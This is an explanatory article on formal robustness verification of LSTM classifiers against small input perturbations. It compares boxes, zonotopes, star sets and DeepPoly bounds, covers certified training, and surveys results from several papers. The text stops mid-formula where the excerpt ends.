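# Polyhedral verification of LSTM classifiers under bounded input perturbations

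## What does it mean to certify an LSTM classifier?

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network for sequences such as audio, sensor readings or sentences. It reads one piece of the sequence, or *frame*, per time step and passes two vectors from each step to the next, so an early frame can still influence the result. An LSTM classifier computes one score per class after the last frame and predicts the class with the highest score. As with other neural networks, an attacker can often change its prediction with an *adversarial example*, an input altered too slightly for a person to notice. Certifying the classifier on an input means proving that no alteration up to a stated size changes its prediction. A *verifier* is a program that looks for such a proof.

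*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a speaker who says "stop" to a speech-command classifier. Earlier attacks on speech recognisers had shown that a little added noise can make such a model output "go", which could cause an accident in automated traffic control. A tester can try thousands of noisy recordings of "stop", but infinitely many noise patterns are possible below any given volume, and a certificate proves that the label stays "stop" for all of them.

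Certifying an LSTM classifier means proving a modest property, that the label stays the same when the input changes a little. A formula can express this property, but nobody can write down a formula for which sounds count as the word "stop". Bollig (2026) makes the same point about pictures of dogs and cats in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, and adds that with such a formula one would probably not need the network.

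### The LSTM update

Write $x^{(t)}$ for the frame at time step $t$, $h^{(t)}$ for the *hidden state* and $c^{(t)}$ for the *cell state*, the two vectors that the network passes on. In the form that Ryou and colleagues use, up to notation, one step computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
f^{(t)} &= W_f\,[x^{(t)}, h^{(t-1)}] + b_f \\
i^{(t)} &= W_i\,[x^{(t)}, h^{(t-1)}] + b_i \\
g^{(t)} &= W_g\,[x^{(t)}, h^{(t-1)}] + b_g \\
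o^{(t)} &= W_o\,[x^{(t)}, h^{(t-1)}] + b_o \\
c^{(t)} &= \sigma(f^{(t)}) \odot c^{(t-1)} + \sigma(i^{(t)}) \odot \tanh(g^{(t)}) \\
h^{(t)} &= \sigma(o^{(t)}) \odot \tanh(c^{(t)})
\end{aligned}
$$

The square brackets join two vectors into one, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid function $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Training sets the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$, which stay fixed during verification.

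The first four lines compute the pre-activations of the forget, input, candidate and output gates. Each is a weighted sum of the current frame and the previous hidden state, plus a constant. The fifth line updates the cell state. The forget gate $\sigma(f^{(t)})$ multiplies each entry of the old cell state by a factor between 0 and 1, where a factor near 0 erases the entry and a factor near 1 keeps it. The candidate gate $\tanh(g^{(t)})$ supplies new content, and the input gate $\sigma(i^{(t)})$ sets how much of it is added. In the last line, the output gate $\sigma(o^{(t)})$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which is carried to the next step. After the last frame, a final linear layer turns the hidden state into the class scores. In networks with several LSTM layers, each layer after the first takes the hidden states of the layer below as its input frames.

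### Which inputs the proof must cover

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, the first work to give guaranteed robustness bounds for LSTMs, let each frame move within a ball around its original value $x_0^{(t)}$:

$$\mathbb{B}_p(x_0^{(t)}, \varepsilon) = \{\, x : \lVert x - x_0^{(t)} \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation radius*, and $p$ determines how we measure the change. For $p = \infty$, each value in the frame may change by at most $\varepsilon$. For $p = 2$, the bound applies to the Euclidean length of the change, and for $p = 1$, to the sum of the absolute changes. Since each frame has its own ball, the change to a whole sequence of $m$ frames can reach $m^{1/p}\varepsilon$. For four frames, this is $2\varepsilon$ under $p = 2$ and $\varepsilon$ under $p = \infty$.

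The attacker may alter one frame or all of them. Ko and colleagues study both cases. Perturbing every frame resembles camera noise, while perturbing a single frame matters for text, where the least noticeable attack may change one word. Ryou and colleagues consider it more natural to let the attacker alter the entire input, which also suits the noisy "stop". For speech, they bound the change to the raw sound samples, so the proof must also cover the audio preprocessing. Radii from the two settings are not directly comparable, because the set of inputs with one altered frame lies inside the set with all frames altered. On the same network, a one-frame radius is therefore at least as large as an all-frame radius.

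### The property, and what counts as a proof

Let $y$ be the correct class and $z_i(x)$ the score of class $i$ on input sequence $x$. The *margin* against class $i$ is $z_y(x) - z_i(x)$. The verifier has to show that

$$z_y(x) - z_i(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every allowed } x \text{ and every } i \neq y.$$

A classifier for the 35 words of the Google Speech Commands dataset therefore has 34 margins to check per recording, and certification fails if any of them falls to zero or below.

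Because nobody can evaluate the margin at every allowed input, a verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin for each wrong class. A bound that holds for every allowed input is *sound*. If all the bounds are positive, the input has a *certificate*.

Ko and colleagues use a stricter test, which compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each other class. Passing it proves the property, but the property can also hold when the test fails. Suppose the correct score ranges from 2 to 5 and a rival score is always one point lower. The margin is always 1, but the test fails because it compares 2 with 4. Ryou and colleagues bound the difference between the scores directly, which can avoid this problem.

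The verifier computes the bounds by *over-approximation*. The states that an LSTM can reach from the allowed inputs form a complicated curved set, so at each step the verifier replaces it with a simpler set that contains it, such as a box (one interval per variable) or a polyhedron (linear inequalities that may relate variables to each other). The simpler set usually also includes spurious points, which no allowed input produces. If every point in the final set belongs to "stop", so does every real output, so the certificate is always correct. If part of the set belongs to "go", the verifier cannot tell from the set alone whether that part contains a real adversarial example or only spurious points.

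A toy case from Ryou and colleagues shows the second possibility. They take one LSTM cell with two classes, which reads a single number $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2. Their first lower bound on the margin is −0.11, which doesn't certify the cell. Because there is only one input variable, we can evaluate the margin directly from their printed formulas. Its minimum is about 0.10, at $x = 1.2$, so the cell is in fact robust. After they tighten the bounds for this particular case, a step known as *refinement*, the lower bound rises to 0.01. This is still well below the true minimum, but any positive lower bound is enough to certify the cell.

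Logicians call a method of this sort sound but *incomplete*, because it never certifies an input wrongly but fails to certify some inputs that are robust. The verifier in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) accordingly returns either "verified" or "unknown", never "not robust". The paper's experiments give some idea of how often an "unknown" results from a loose bound. On small LSTMs that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Lin and Hong raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 towards 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until the plain verifier first failed, then tried refinement at that same radius. For a network with 32 hidden units that reads the image as one frame, the plain verifier failed on 16 of 50 images within this range, and refinement certified 14 of them. With seven frames, the plain verifier failed on all 50, and refinement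 certified 8. Each of these successes proves that the earlier failure came from a loose bound. The other 42 images remain undecided, since the refinement had a limited budget and may itself have been too weak. The demonstrated gain is also small, because each success shows only that the plain verifier failed at least one step of 0.001 too early.

### Attack and proof

An attack searches for an adversarial example, usually by following the gradient of the scores. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust at that radius, but finding none does not prove robustness, because a better attack might still succeed. An incomplete verifier can prove robustness, but its failure to do so does not prove that an adversarial example exists. For a given input, the size of the smallest harmful perturbation lies between the largest radius that a verifier can certify and the size of the smallest attack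 that anyone has found.

Ko and colleagues found the certified radius on MNIST by binary search on $\varepsilon$ and compared it with the perturbation size found by an attack that they adapted to sequences. The table below shows the averages for LSTMs with 32 hidden units and $p = \infty$. The last column is the attack figure divided by the certified radius.

| Frames | Certified radius | Size of attack found | Ratio |
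|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16.0 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 31.8 |

Robustness is undecided for the wide range of perturbation sizes between the two columns. Loose bounds or a weak attack could explain the gap. The attack prioritized finding any adversarial example over finding a small one, so smaller ones may well exist. An estimate without guarantees, based on how steeply the scores can change near the input, falls between the columns, at 0.0765 for the four-frame network. But the certified radius halves from 4 to 14 frames while the perturbations found by the attack get no smaller, so loose bounds probably account for a good part of the growing gap.

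Later papers mostly fix $\varepsilon$ and report the *certified fraction*, the share of tested inputs for which the verifier found a certificate. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it "verification accuracy" in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, which introduced the verifier DeepPrism, but it is quite different from the classifier's accuracy. Papers also differ in which inputs they test. Ryou and colleagues test only inputs that the network classifies correctly. With their verifier, Prover, they certified 91% of 100 such digits at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for a four-frame network with 96.1% test accuracy. If that sample is typical, about 87% of all test images would be both correctly classified and certified. Lin and Hong take the first 50 images, whether or not the network classifies them correctly, and try to certify whichever label it predicts,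 so a certificate for a misclassified image proves that the wrong answer is stable.

For speech, the certified fraction falls quickly as the noise gets louder. On Google Speech Commands, DeepPrism certified 46% of the tested recordings against noise at −100 decibels relative to the recording, a peak one hundred-thousandth that of the speech. At −80 decibels, or one ten-thousandth, it certified 3%. A recording of "stop" certified at one of these levels is protected against very faint noise but has no guarantee against anything louder. The experiment does not show whether the 97% of recordings left uncertified at −80 decibels are open to attack.

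### Why LSTMs are harder than ReLU networks

Most work on verification has dealt with feedforward networks, which read the whole input at once, and often with the ReLU activation $\max(0, v)$. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Once we fix whether each neuron's input is above or below zero, the network reduces to a single linear function. An exact solver can in principle work through all the cases, but finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is NP-hard even for these networks, so the running time can grow very quickly with network size.

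Lin and Hong's refinement splits a neuron's input range. Splitting a ReLU neuron's range at zero removes its approximation error completely, because the function is a straight line on each half. The sigmoid and tanh in an LSTM curve throughout their range, so splitting gives a tighter enclosure on each half but always leaves some error.

The products in the last two lines of the update are also hard to bound, because in general both factors vary with the input. To enclose a curve in one variable, a verifier needs a line above and a line below, and there are formulas for the best lines for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The surface $\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$ is neither convex nor concave. To enclose it, the verifier needs a plane above and a plane below, and Ryou and colleagues note that the best planes have no closed-form solution. Every hidden unit has three such products at every time step, so one layer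 of 32 units that reads four frames contains 384. The factors are also not independent, since all the gates read the same frame and the same hidden state.

Recurrence also adds slack, because the verifier's enclosure at one step is the input to the next. Slack from the first frame passes through every later gate, and more is added along the way. Ryou and colleagues perturbed one slice of a seven-slice image at a time and found smaller certified radii for the early slices, which they attribute to this accumulation. Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern in digits recorded as pen strokes, with larger radii for later points, but they attribute it to the classifier itself being more sensitive to early points, since an early point affects everything drawn after it. Both effects may be present, and certified radii alone cannot separate them.

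Longer sequences are harder to certify. When the number of frames rose from four to seven, with 32 units and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in both cases, Prover's certified fraction fell from 91% to 63%, while the classifier's accuracy barely changed (96.1% and 96.5%). DeepPrism's certified fraction fell from 83% to 53% between networks of the same two shapes, at $\varepsilon = 0.012$. Wider layers did not cause a similar drop, as Prover certified 95% with four frames and 128 units.

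## Which shapes can stand for the set of possible hidden states?

At each time step, the verifier encloses the reachable hidden and cell states in a simpler set, drawn from a family of shapes that its designers choose in advance. It first applies an *affine map*, a weighted sum plus a constant, to the shape to get the gate pre-activations. It then applies the *gate products*, the multiplications $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ and $\sigma(x)\,y$ inside the cell. Families of shapes differ in how much memory they need and in how many relations between variables they preserve through these steps.

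A small example shows what a lost relation can cost. Let $x$ be an input value in $[-1, 1]$, and suppose the verifier has established for two entries of the hidden state that

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.2x + 0.1 &\le h_1 \le 0.2x + 0.3, \\
0.2x &\le h_2 \le 0.2x + 0.05.
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose also that the certificate requires $h_1 - h_2 > 0$. With one interval per variable, $h_1$ lies in $[-0.1, 0.5]$ and $h_2$ in $[-0.2, 0.25]$, so the best guarantee is $h_1 - h_2 \ge -0.1 - 0.25 = -0.35$. To reach that value, $x$ would have to be $-1$ in the first line and $1$ in the second. If the verifier keeps the relation to $x$, the two terms $0.2x$ cancel:

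$$h_1 - h_2 \ge (0.2x + 0.1) - (0.2x + 0.05) = 0.05.$$

The same facts about the network give a certificate in one case and an "unknown" in the other.

### Boxes

A *box* gives each variable its own interval $[l_i, u_i]$ and records no relation between variables. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, set out the rules for pushing a box through an LSTM. For a weighted sum $a^\top z + b$, the new interval runs from $\mu - r$ to $\mu + r$, with

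$$\mu = \tfrac12\, a^\top (l + u) + b, \qquad r = \tfrac12\, |a|^\top (u - l).$$

An increasing function such as the sigmoid or tanh maps the endpoints of an interval to the endpoints of the new interval. The product of two variables takes its extreme values at the corners of the rectangle formed by their intervals, so the verifier multiplies each endpoint of one interval by each endpoint of the other and takes the smallest and largest of the four results. Earlier work on boxes for feedforward networks did not need this product rule. It is standard interval arithmetic, which Jia and colleagues applied to the LSTM's gates.

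Each rule gives the tightest interval for its own operation if the inputs vary independently. They rarely do, and the intervals get looser from one operation to the next. Suppose that every time step rotates a pair of state entries by 45 degrees in their plane. The true set keeps its size, but the smallest box around a rotated square has sides $\sqrt2$ times as long, and the next step rotates this larger box. After seven steps the sides are about 11 times their original length, and after 14 steps 128 times. In a real LSTM, the gates also shrink intervals. Still, Jia and colleagues expect box bounds to be loose for recurrent networks because looseness can grow along the long chain of computations.

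A box takes two numbers per variable to store at every frame, and pushing it through a layer takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

### General polyhedra

A *polyhedron* is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, $Az \le b$, each of which can involve any of the variables. In the example, the tightest polyhedron for $(h_1, h_2)$ combines the two intervals with $0.05 \le h_1 - h_2 \le 0.3$. It is a hexagon with area 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the box. A polyhedron can also enclose a gate product with any number of planes.

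The number of inequalities can grow quickly when the verifier eliminates variables it no longer needs. To get the hexagon, we eliminate $x$ from six inequalities, three that bound $x$ from below and three that bound it from above. The standard procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, pairs every lower bound with every upper bound. This gives nine inequalities here, of which three are trivially true and six describe the hexagon. With 100 bounds on each side there would be 10,000 pairs, and the next elimination starts from whatever remains. Many of the new inequalities are redundant, but finding out which ones requires solving further optimization problems. An affine map that merges many variables into fewer ones requires this kind of elimination, and the LSTM applies such maps at every step.

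A verifier could store the corners instead. Applying an affine map is then easy, because it only has to map each corner. But a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners. For a layer with 32 hidden units, that is $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) corners for the hidden state alone and $2^{64}$ (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$) for the hidden and cell states together. The perturbation ball for $p = 1$ has the opposite problem, with only $2n$ corners but $2^n$ flat faces (*facets*). Neither description stays small in general, so practical verifiers restrict the polyhedra they allow.

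### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* describes all variables through a shared list of unknowns, the *error terms* $e_i$, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1:

$$z = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, e_i.$$

The vector $a_0$ is the centre, and $a_i$ sets how far each variable moves with $e_i$. Two variables are related if they share an error term. In the example, $x = e_1$, $h_1 = 0.2 + 0.2e_1 + 0.1e_2$ and $h_2 = 0.025 + 0.2e_1 + 0.025e_3$. Then $h_1 - h_2 = 0.175 + 0.1e_2 - 0.025e_3$, which is at least 0.05, so the zonotope loses no precision here.

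Affine maps are exact, because the verifier simply applies the matrix to the centre and to each $a_i$. The interval of a variable runs from its centre minus the sum of its absolute coefficients to its centre plus that sum. A nonlinear function needs an enclosure between two parallel lines, or two parallel planes if it has two inputs. Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN* (2021), the first verifier to carry zonotopes through LSTMs, treat each gate product as a single function of this kind. If the planes are $p_1x + p_2y + C_1$ below and $p_1x + p_2y + C_2$ above, the product becomes

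$$\sigma(x)\tanh(y) = p_1x + p_2y + \frac{C_1 + C_2}{2} + \frac{C_2 - C_1}{2}\, e_{\text{new}}.$$

The gap between the planes becomes one new error term in the zonotope. No other variable shares this term at first, but later steps carry it along. For a 784-pixel MNIST image split into four frames and a layer of 32 units, the input contributes 784 error terms and the 384 gate products contribute up to 384 more, so each entry of the final hidden state can have 1,168 coefficients. The number of terms grows linearly with the number of time steps, much more slowly than the number of corners of a polyhedron.

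Du and colleagues compared Cert-RNN with POPQORN, the earlier verifier by Ko and colleagues, on eight plain recurrent networks and nine LSTMs for MNIST, and on one network of each type for three other datasets. Cert-RNN certified a larger average radius in every case and was generally much faster. It can also certify against changes to all frames at once, though the certified radii are smaller than for changes to a single frame.

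Parallel planes can give loose bounds when the input range is wide. On $[-2, 2]$, Cert-RNN bounds $\tanh$ with two lines parallel to its chord, which has slope about 0.48. The lines lie about 0.28 above and below the chord, so the upper one reaches 1.25 at $x = 2$, although the maximum of $\tanh$ on this range is about 0.96. A box has the correct maximum, but neither shape contains the other, because at $x = 0$ the box includes every value from −0.96 to 0.96, while the zonotope between the parallel lines includes only values within ±0.28.

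In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) combine both shapes in *InterZono*, the intersection of a main zonotope, which carries the relations, and a supporting box, which the verifier rebuilds at every nonlinear operation. The verifier never computes the intersection. It gets each interval by taking the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds, then uses these narrower intervals to place the next planes. This adds little computation, but the resulting bounds can be looser than the best bounds over the intersection.

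The table shows the share of test reviews certified on two sentiment datasets, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp.

| Dataset and network | Zonotope | InterZono | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM, 32 units | 6.80% | 14.81% | 2.18 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM, 64 units | 5.79% | 10.58% | 1.83 |
| Yelp, LSTM, 32 units | 15.67% | 27.37% | 1.75 |
| Yelp, LSTM, 64 units | 14.32% | 22.60% | 1.58 |

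Zhang and colleagues do not give the radius for this comparison, so the ratios are more informative than the percentages. On LSTMs, InterZono took about as long as the plain zonotope for Rotten Tomatoes and 12 to 21% longer for Yelp. On gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but simpler, it certified at most 6% more reviews than the plain zonotope. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between LSTMs and GRUs to the larger number of nonlinear operations in an LSTM, which creates more opportunities for the box to improve precision. Lin and colleagues describe InterZono as twice as precise as the zonotope, which fits the best LSTM result but not the typical one.

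### Star sets

A *star set* generalizes the zonotope. It also has a centre $c$ and direction vectors $v_i$, but the weights on these vectors may satisfy any linear inequalities, where a zonotope only allows each to range from −1 to 1:

$$\Theta = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\Big\}.$$

Any polyhedron can be written in this form by taking the coordinates as weights. The advantage is that an affine map changes $c$ and the $v_i$ but not the inequalities, so no variables have to be eliminated. To cut the set with another inequality, the verifier adds a row to $C$. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool built on star sets, reports that these simpler operations make its exact star method for feedforward networks much faster than the corresponding polyhedron method.

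Finding the interval of values a neuron can take is harder with a star than with a zonotope, because the verifier has to solve a linear program for each end. Nonlinear functions also make the representation grow. For ReLU, the exact method splits a star in two whenever a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, so $k$ such neurons can produce $2^k$ stars. Sigmoid and tanh have no finite exact split, so the verifier can instead add one new weight to the star for each neuron, with linear inequalities that enclose the curve. The resulting star may include states the network can't reach.

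There is less evidence for using star sets on recurrent networks than the papers' titles suggest. Tran and colleagues published a star method for recurrent networks in 2023, but Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, say it covers only plain networks without gates. They set out to extend the method to LSTMs, which requires a rule for multiplying two stars. They assert that the entry-by-entry product of two stars is also a star, whose centre is the product of the two centres and whose matrix holds the two lists of direction vectors in separate blocks.

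This rule cannot be right as printed. The matrix has twice as many rows as the centre has entries, so the two cannot be added. The rule also omits the product of the two variations. For example, if $x = 1 + \alpha$ and $y = 1 + \beta$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between −1 and 1, then $xy = 1 + \alpha + \beta + \alpha\beta$, which can reach 4. Even with the dimensions fixed, an enclosure that keeps only $1 + \alpha + \beta$ reaches at most 3, so it is unsound because it misses possible values of $xy$.

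Pal and Johnson's results on recordings of Japanese vowels give another reason for doubt. With changes of 50% of the mean value, their method labels 68% of the sequences robust when one feature may change at all time steps, and 75% when all twelve features may change. The second set of perturbations should contain the first, so an exact method could not find more sequences robust under the second. Perhaps the size of the change differed between the two settings. But without a sound product rule, none of these percentages are certified fractions in the sense used here.

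*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) continues in this direction with hybrid zonotopes, which add linear constraints and some two-valued weights to ordinary zonotopes. It covers networks in a feedback loop, not classifiers.

### The restricted polyhedra of DeepPoly

*DeepPoly*, which Singh and colleagues introduced for feedforward networks in 2019, puts the network's variables in order of computation and allows exactly two linear inequalities for each. Ryou and colleagues, who brought it to LSTMs in Prover, define it as follows. Every neuron $x_j$ has an interval and one linear bound on each side, in terms of earlier neurons only:

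$$
\begin{aligned}
l_j &\le x_j \le u_j, \\
\sum_{i<j} a_i x_i + b &\le x_j \le \sum_{i<j} a'_i x_i + b'.
\end{aligned}
$$

The worked example has this form, with $x$ as the earlier neuron. The variables $h_1$ and $h_2$ are related only through $x$. The verifier recovers this relation by *back-substitution*, which replaces each variable in a linear expression with its linear bounds until only input variables remain.

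The verifier bounds an affine map exactly, because the lower and upper bounds both equal the weighted sum. For a gate product, it needs one *bounding plane* below and one above. These planes only have to be valid over the rectangle spanned by the two factors' intervals. If the intervals are too wide, the planes must also hold at points the network never reaches, which makes them looser.

Storage grows linearly with the number of neurons. Each product has two planes with three coefficients each, so the 384 products in the MNIST network require 2,304 numbers, plus their intervals. The affine gates require only the network's own weights. In a zonotope, by contrast, every new variable carries coefficients for all the earlier error terms. DeepPoly avoids this, which saves memory, but its verifier takes longer to run because it must go back through the earlier steps whenever it computes a bound.

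Like a zonotope, DeepPoly encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions, but these need not be parallel. For ReLU on $[-1, 2]$, the best parallel lines are 2/3 apart vertically and enclose an area of 2. DeepPoly can keep the same upper line but use $y = x$ as the lower line, which touches the curve from 0 to 2 and reduces the area to 1.5.

If DeepPoly uses the zonotope's parallel planes and the same intervals, both give identical bounds on any linear expression. For each neuron, back-substitution subtracts half the gap between the planes times the absolute value of that neuron's coefficient, and the zonotope's new error term contributes the same amount. DeepPoly can therefore always match a zonotope, and being free to choose the slopes can let it do better. Whether it does depends on how the verifier chooses the planes, because a plane that is tightest for one product may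 be a poor choice for bounding the final margin.

Ryou and colleagues rank DeepPoly as faster than general polyhedra and more precise than zonotopes for analysing neural networks. However, Du and colleagues found that Cert-RNN, which uses parallel planes, certified larger radii than POPQORN, which, like DeepPoly, bounds each nonlinear operation by linear functions with free slopes and traces them back to the input. A more restricted shape can therefore outperform a more flexible one if its planes are better chosen.

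Unlike general polyhedra and star sets, DeepPoly is also limited to one lower plane per gate product, even when a second plane would be tighter on part of the rectangle. The table compares the five families.

| Shape | Affine map | Enclosure of a gate product | Growth over the time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Loses relations | One interval | None |
| General polyhedron | Exact, but may need elimination | Any number of planes | Can be exponential |
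| Zonotope | Exact | Two parallel planes | One error term per product |
| Star set | Exact | Any number of planes | One weight per product, plus inequalities |
| DeepPoly | Exact | One plane below, one above, with free slopes | Two planes and an interval per product |

### Training a network to suit the shape

So far the network has been fixed, and a better shape was the only way to a better bound. One can also train the network so that a crude shape suffices. Jia and colleagues did this with boxes. They push the box of allowed inputs through the network, compute an upper bound $u$ on the *loss* (the error measure that training reduces), and minimize

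$$(1 - \kappa)\,\text{loss} + \kappa\, u,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the worst case. Because the interval rules consist of ordinary sums, products and maxima, the usual gradient methods still work.

The test used film reviews from the IMDB dataset and allowed an attacker to replace every word with a similar one from a fixed list. The median review has $10^{31}$ variants. The attack column below gives the share of 1,000 reviews that the LSTM still classified correctly after a search for harmful substitutions, and the last column gives the fraction certified with boxes.

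| Training of the LSTM | Correct under attack | Certified with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| With random substitutions added to the data | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Against interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true share of robust reviews lies between the two columns. For the network trained against interval bounds, the columns differ by only 1.7 percentage points, which is the most a more precise shape could add to the certified share. For the network trained with random substitutions, boxes certify none of the reviews, and a third remain undecided.

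A toy task tests whether boxes stay tight over many time steps. The LSTM reads between 3 and 10 words and must decide whether the first and last are the same, while an attacker may replace each word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training against interval bounds, Jia and colleagues certified all 1,000 test sequences. Boxes therefore need not grow out of control in a recurrent network, since a gate close to zero shrinks an interval to almost nothing, and training can teach the network to use its gates this way. The task is favorable to boxes, though, because the sequences are short and the perturbed words are exactly those the network should ignore. Even so, the network needed 300 hidden units and 50 epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training before the worst-case term was introduced. Without these, training got stuck.

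When the LSTM was trained on the reviews, its certified fraction on development data was 62.5% if the perturbations grew gradually and 43.7% if they had full size from the start. An epoch took two to four times as long as in standard training. Accuracy on unaltered reviews also falls. For a convolutional network on the same data, it dropped from 89% to 81%.

It is less clear whether tighter shapes improve training. Du and colleagues trained networks against intervals computed with Cert-RNN's tanh bounds and obtained larger certified radii than with plain interval training on all three datasets they tried, which they attribute to the more accurate tanh bounds. However, a network trained against one verifier's bounds probably has an advantage when the same verifier measures the result, so the comparison may overstate the method's benefit.

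Zhang and colleagues trained against InterZono bounds, for changes of up to 0.03 in every value of every word vector. They call RNN-Guard the first certified defence against attacks on several frames, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the LSTM of Jia and colleagues, where every word was open to substitution. For LSTMs with 32 units, the certified fraction rose from 0.41% to 65.29% on Rotten Tomatoes and from zero to 66.39% on Yelp. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.24% to 73.94% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 79.83% to 72.39% on Yelp. One epoch on Rotten Tomatoes took nearly an hour, compared with 9.4 seconds for standard training, and one on Yelp took almost 13 hours. The comparison includes five other training methods but not plain interval training, so we cannot tell whether InterZono improves on a box enough to justify the training time.

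No attack can succeed on an input with a valid certificate, so the share of reviews that withstand an attack must be at least the certified fraction at the same radius. But when Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger, adaptive attack on their Rotten Tomatoes LSTM with 32 units, only 56.80% of the reviews withstood it, although 65.29% were certified. Their plain recurrent network with 32 units has the same problem, with 61.37% withstanding the attack and 65.29% certified. Either the two measurements differ in how they perturb or count the reviews, or some of the certificates are wrong.

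## How is a polyhedral set carried through the time steps?

To follow a set of states through time, a verifier first *unrolls* the network, writing out the $m$ time steps in order like the layers of a feedforward network. Every layer has the same weights, and layer $t$ also receives frame $x^{(t)}$. DeepPoly, the format from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), gives each variable of the unrolled network a lower and an upper linear bound. Back-substitution then replaces each variable in a bound with one of that variable's own bounds, until only the input frames remain.

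### The sign rule

The procedure is easiest to follow in a plain recurrent network, which has no gates:

$$
y^{(t)} = W_h h^{(t-1)} + W_x x^{(t)} + b, \qquad h^{(t)} = \varphi(y^{(t)}).
$$

Here $\varphi$ is a function such as tanh that acts on each entry separately. Suppose that for unit $k$ at step $t$ the verifier already has an interval $[l, u]$ for the pre-activation $y_k^{(t)}$, and two lines that enclose the curve on this interval:

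$$
\alpha^L v + \beta^L \;\le\; \varphi(v) \;\le\; \alpha^U v + \beta^U \qquad \text{for } l \le v \le u.
$$

The margin is a weighted sum of the entries of $h^{(m)}$ plus a constant. The weights are the differences between two rows of the output layer, one for the correct class and one for its rival. To bound the margin from below, the verifier works backwards from the last step:

1. It replaces each hidden variable with a positive coefficient by its lower line, and each one with a negative coefficient by its upper line.
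2. It replaces each pre-activation by its weighted sum of the previous hidden state and the current frame. This step is exact.
3. It adds up all the terms that contain the same variable, so that each variable has a single coefficient.
4. It sets the terms in $x^{(t)}$ aside and repeats the procedure for $h^{(t-1)}$, until it reaches the initial state $h^{(0)}$, which is a known constant.

The verifier uses the upper line for a negative coefficient because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. For example, $h \le 0.5$ implies $-2h \ge -1$. The verifier swaps the two lines to bound the margin from above.

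The verifier must complete step 3 before it checks the next signs. If a hidden unit contributes equally to both scores, its coefficient in the margin is zero, so its uncertainty doesn't affect the margin.

### POPQORN's derivation for two steps

Ko and colleagues derive an upper bound on the score $z_j$ of a network with two time steps. Let $a^{(2)}$ be row $j$ of the output layer and $b_j$ its constant, so that $z_j = a^{(2)} h^{(2)} + b_j$. For each unit, let $\lambda_k^{(2)}$ and $\delta_k^{(2)}$ be the slope and constant term of the line that the sign rule selects. This is the upper line if $a_k^{(2)} \ge 0$ and the lower line otherwise. With $\Lambda^{(2)} = a^{(2)} \odot \lambda^{(2)}$, the first substitution gives

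$$
\begin{aligned}
z_j &\le \Lambda^{(2)} y^{(2)} + a^{(2)}\delta^{(2)} + b_j \\
&= \Lambda^{(2)} W_h\, h^{(1)} + \Lambda^{(2)} W_x\, x^{(2)} + \Lambda^{(2)} b + a^{(2)}\delta^{(2)} + b_j.
\end{aligned}
$$

The right-hand side is again a weighted sum of hidden variables plus other terms, now one step earlier. Its coefficients on $h^{(1)}$ form the row $a^{(1)} = \Lambda^{(2)} W_h$. The verifier reads off their signs, selects lines for step one in the same way, and sets $\Lambda^{(1)} = a^{(1)} \odot \lambda^{(1)}$. The result is

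$$
z_j \le \Lambda^{(1)} W_h\, h^{(0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{2} \left( \Lambda^{(t)} W_x\, x^{(t)} + \Lambda^{(t)} b + a^{(t)} \delta^{(t)} \right) + b_j.
$$

The sum runs to $m$ for $m$ steps. The notation follows Lin and Hong, who write a line as $\alpha v + \beta$. Ko and colleagues write $\alpha(v + \beta)$, so their $\beta$ is the constant term divided by the slope.

### From a linear function to a number

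The bound is now linear in the frames, but a certificate needs a number. Write $s = \Lambda^{(t)} W_x$ for the coefficients on frame $t$, and let the attacker change the frame by $d$ with $\lVert d \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$. Hölder's inequality limits the effect of this change:

$$
s \cdot d \;\le\; \lVert s \rVert_q\, \lVert d \rVert_p \;\le\; \varepsilon \lVert s \rVert_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.
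$$

The norm with exponent $q$ is the *dual norm* of the one with exponent $p$. For $p = \infty$ it is the sum of absolute values, for $p = 2$ it is the Euclidean length, and for $p = 1$ it is the largest absolute value. If $s = (3, -4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the frame can raise the bound by 0.7, 0.5 or 0.4, respectively. Putting the original frames $x_0^{(t)}$ and their largest possible effects into the linear bound gives POPQORN's closing formula:

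$$
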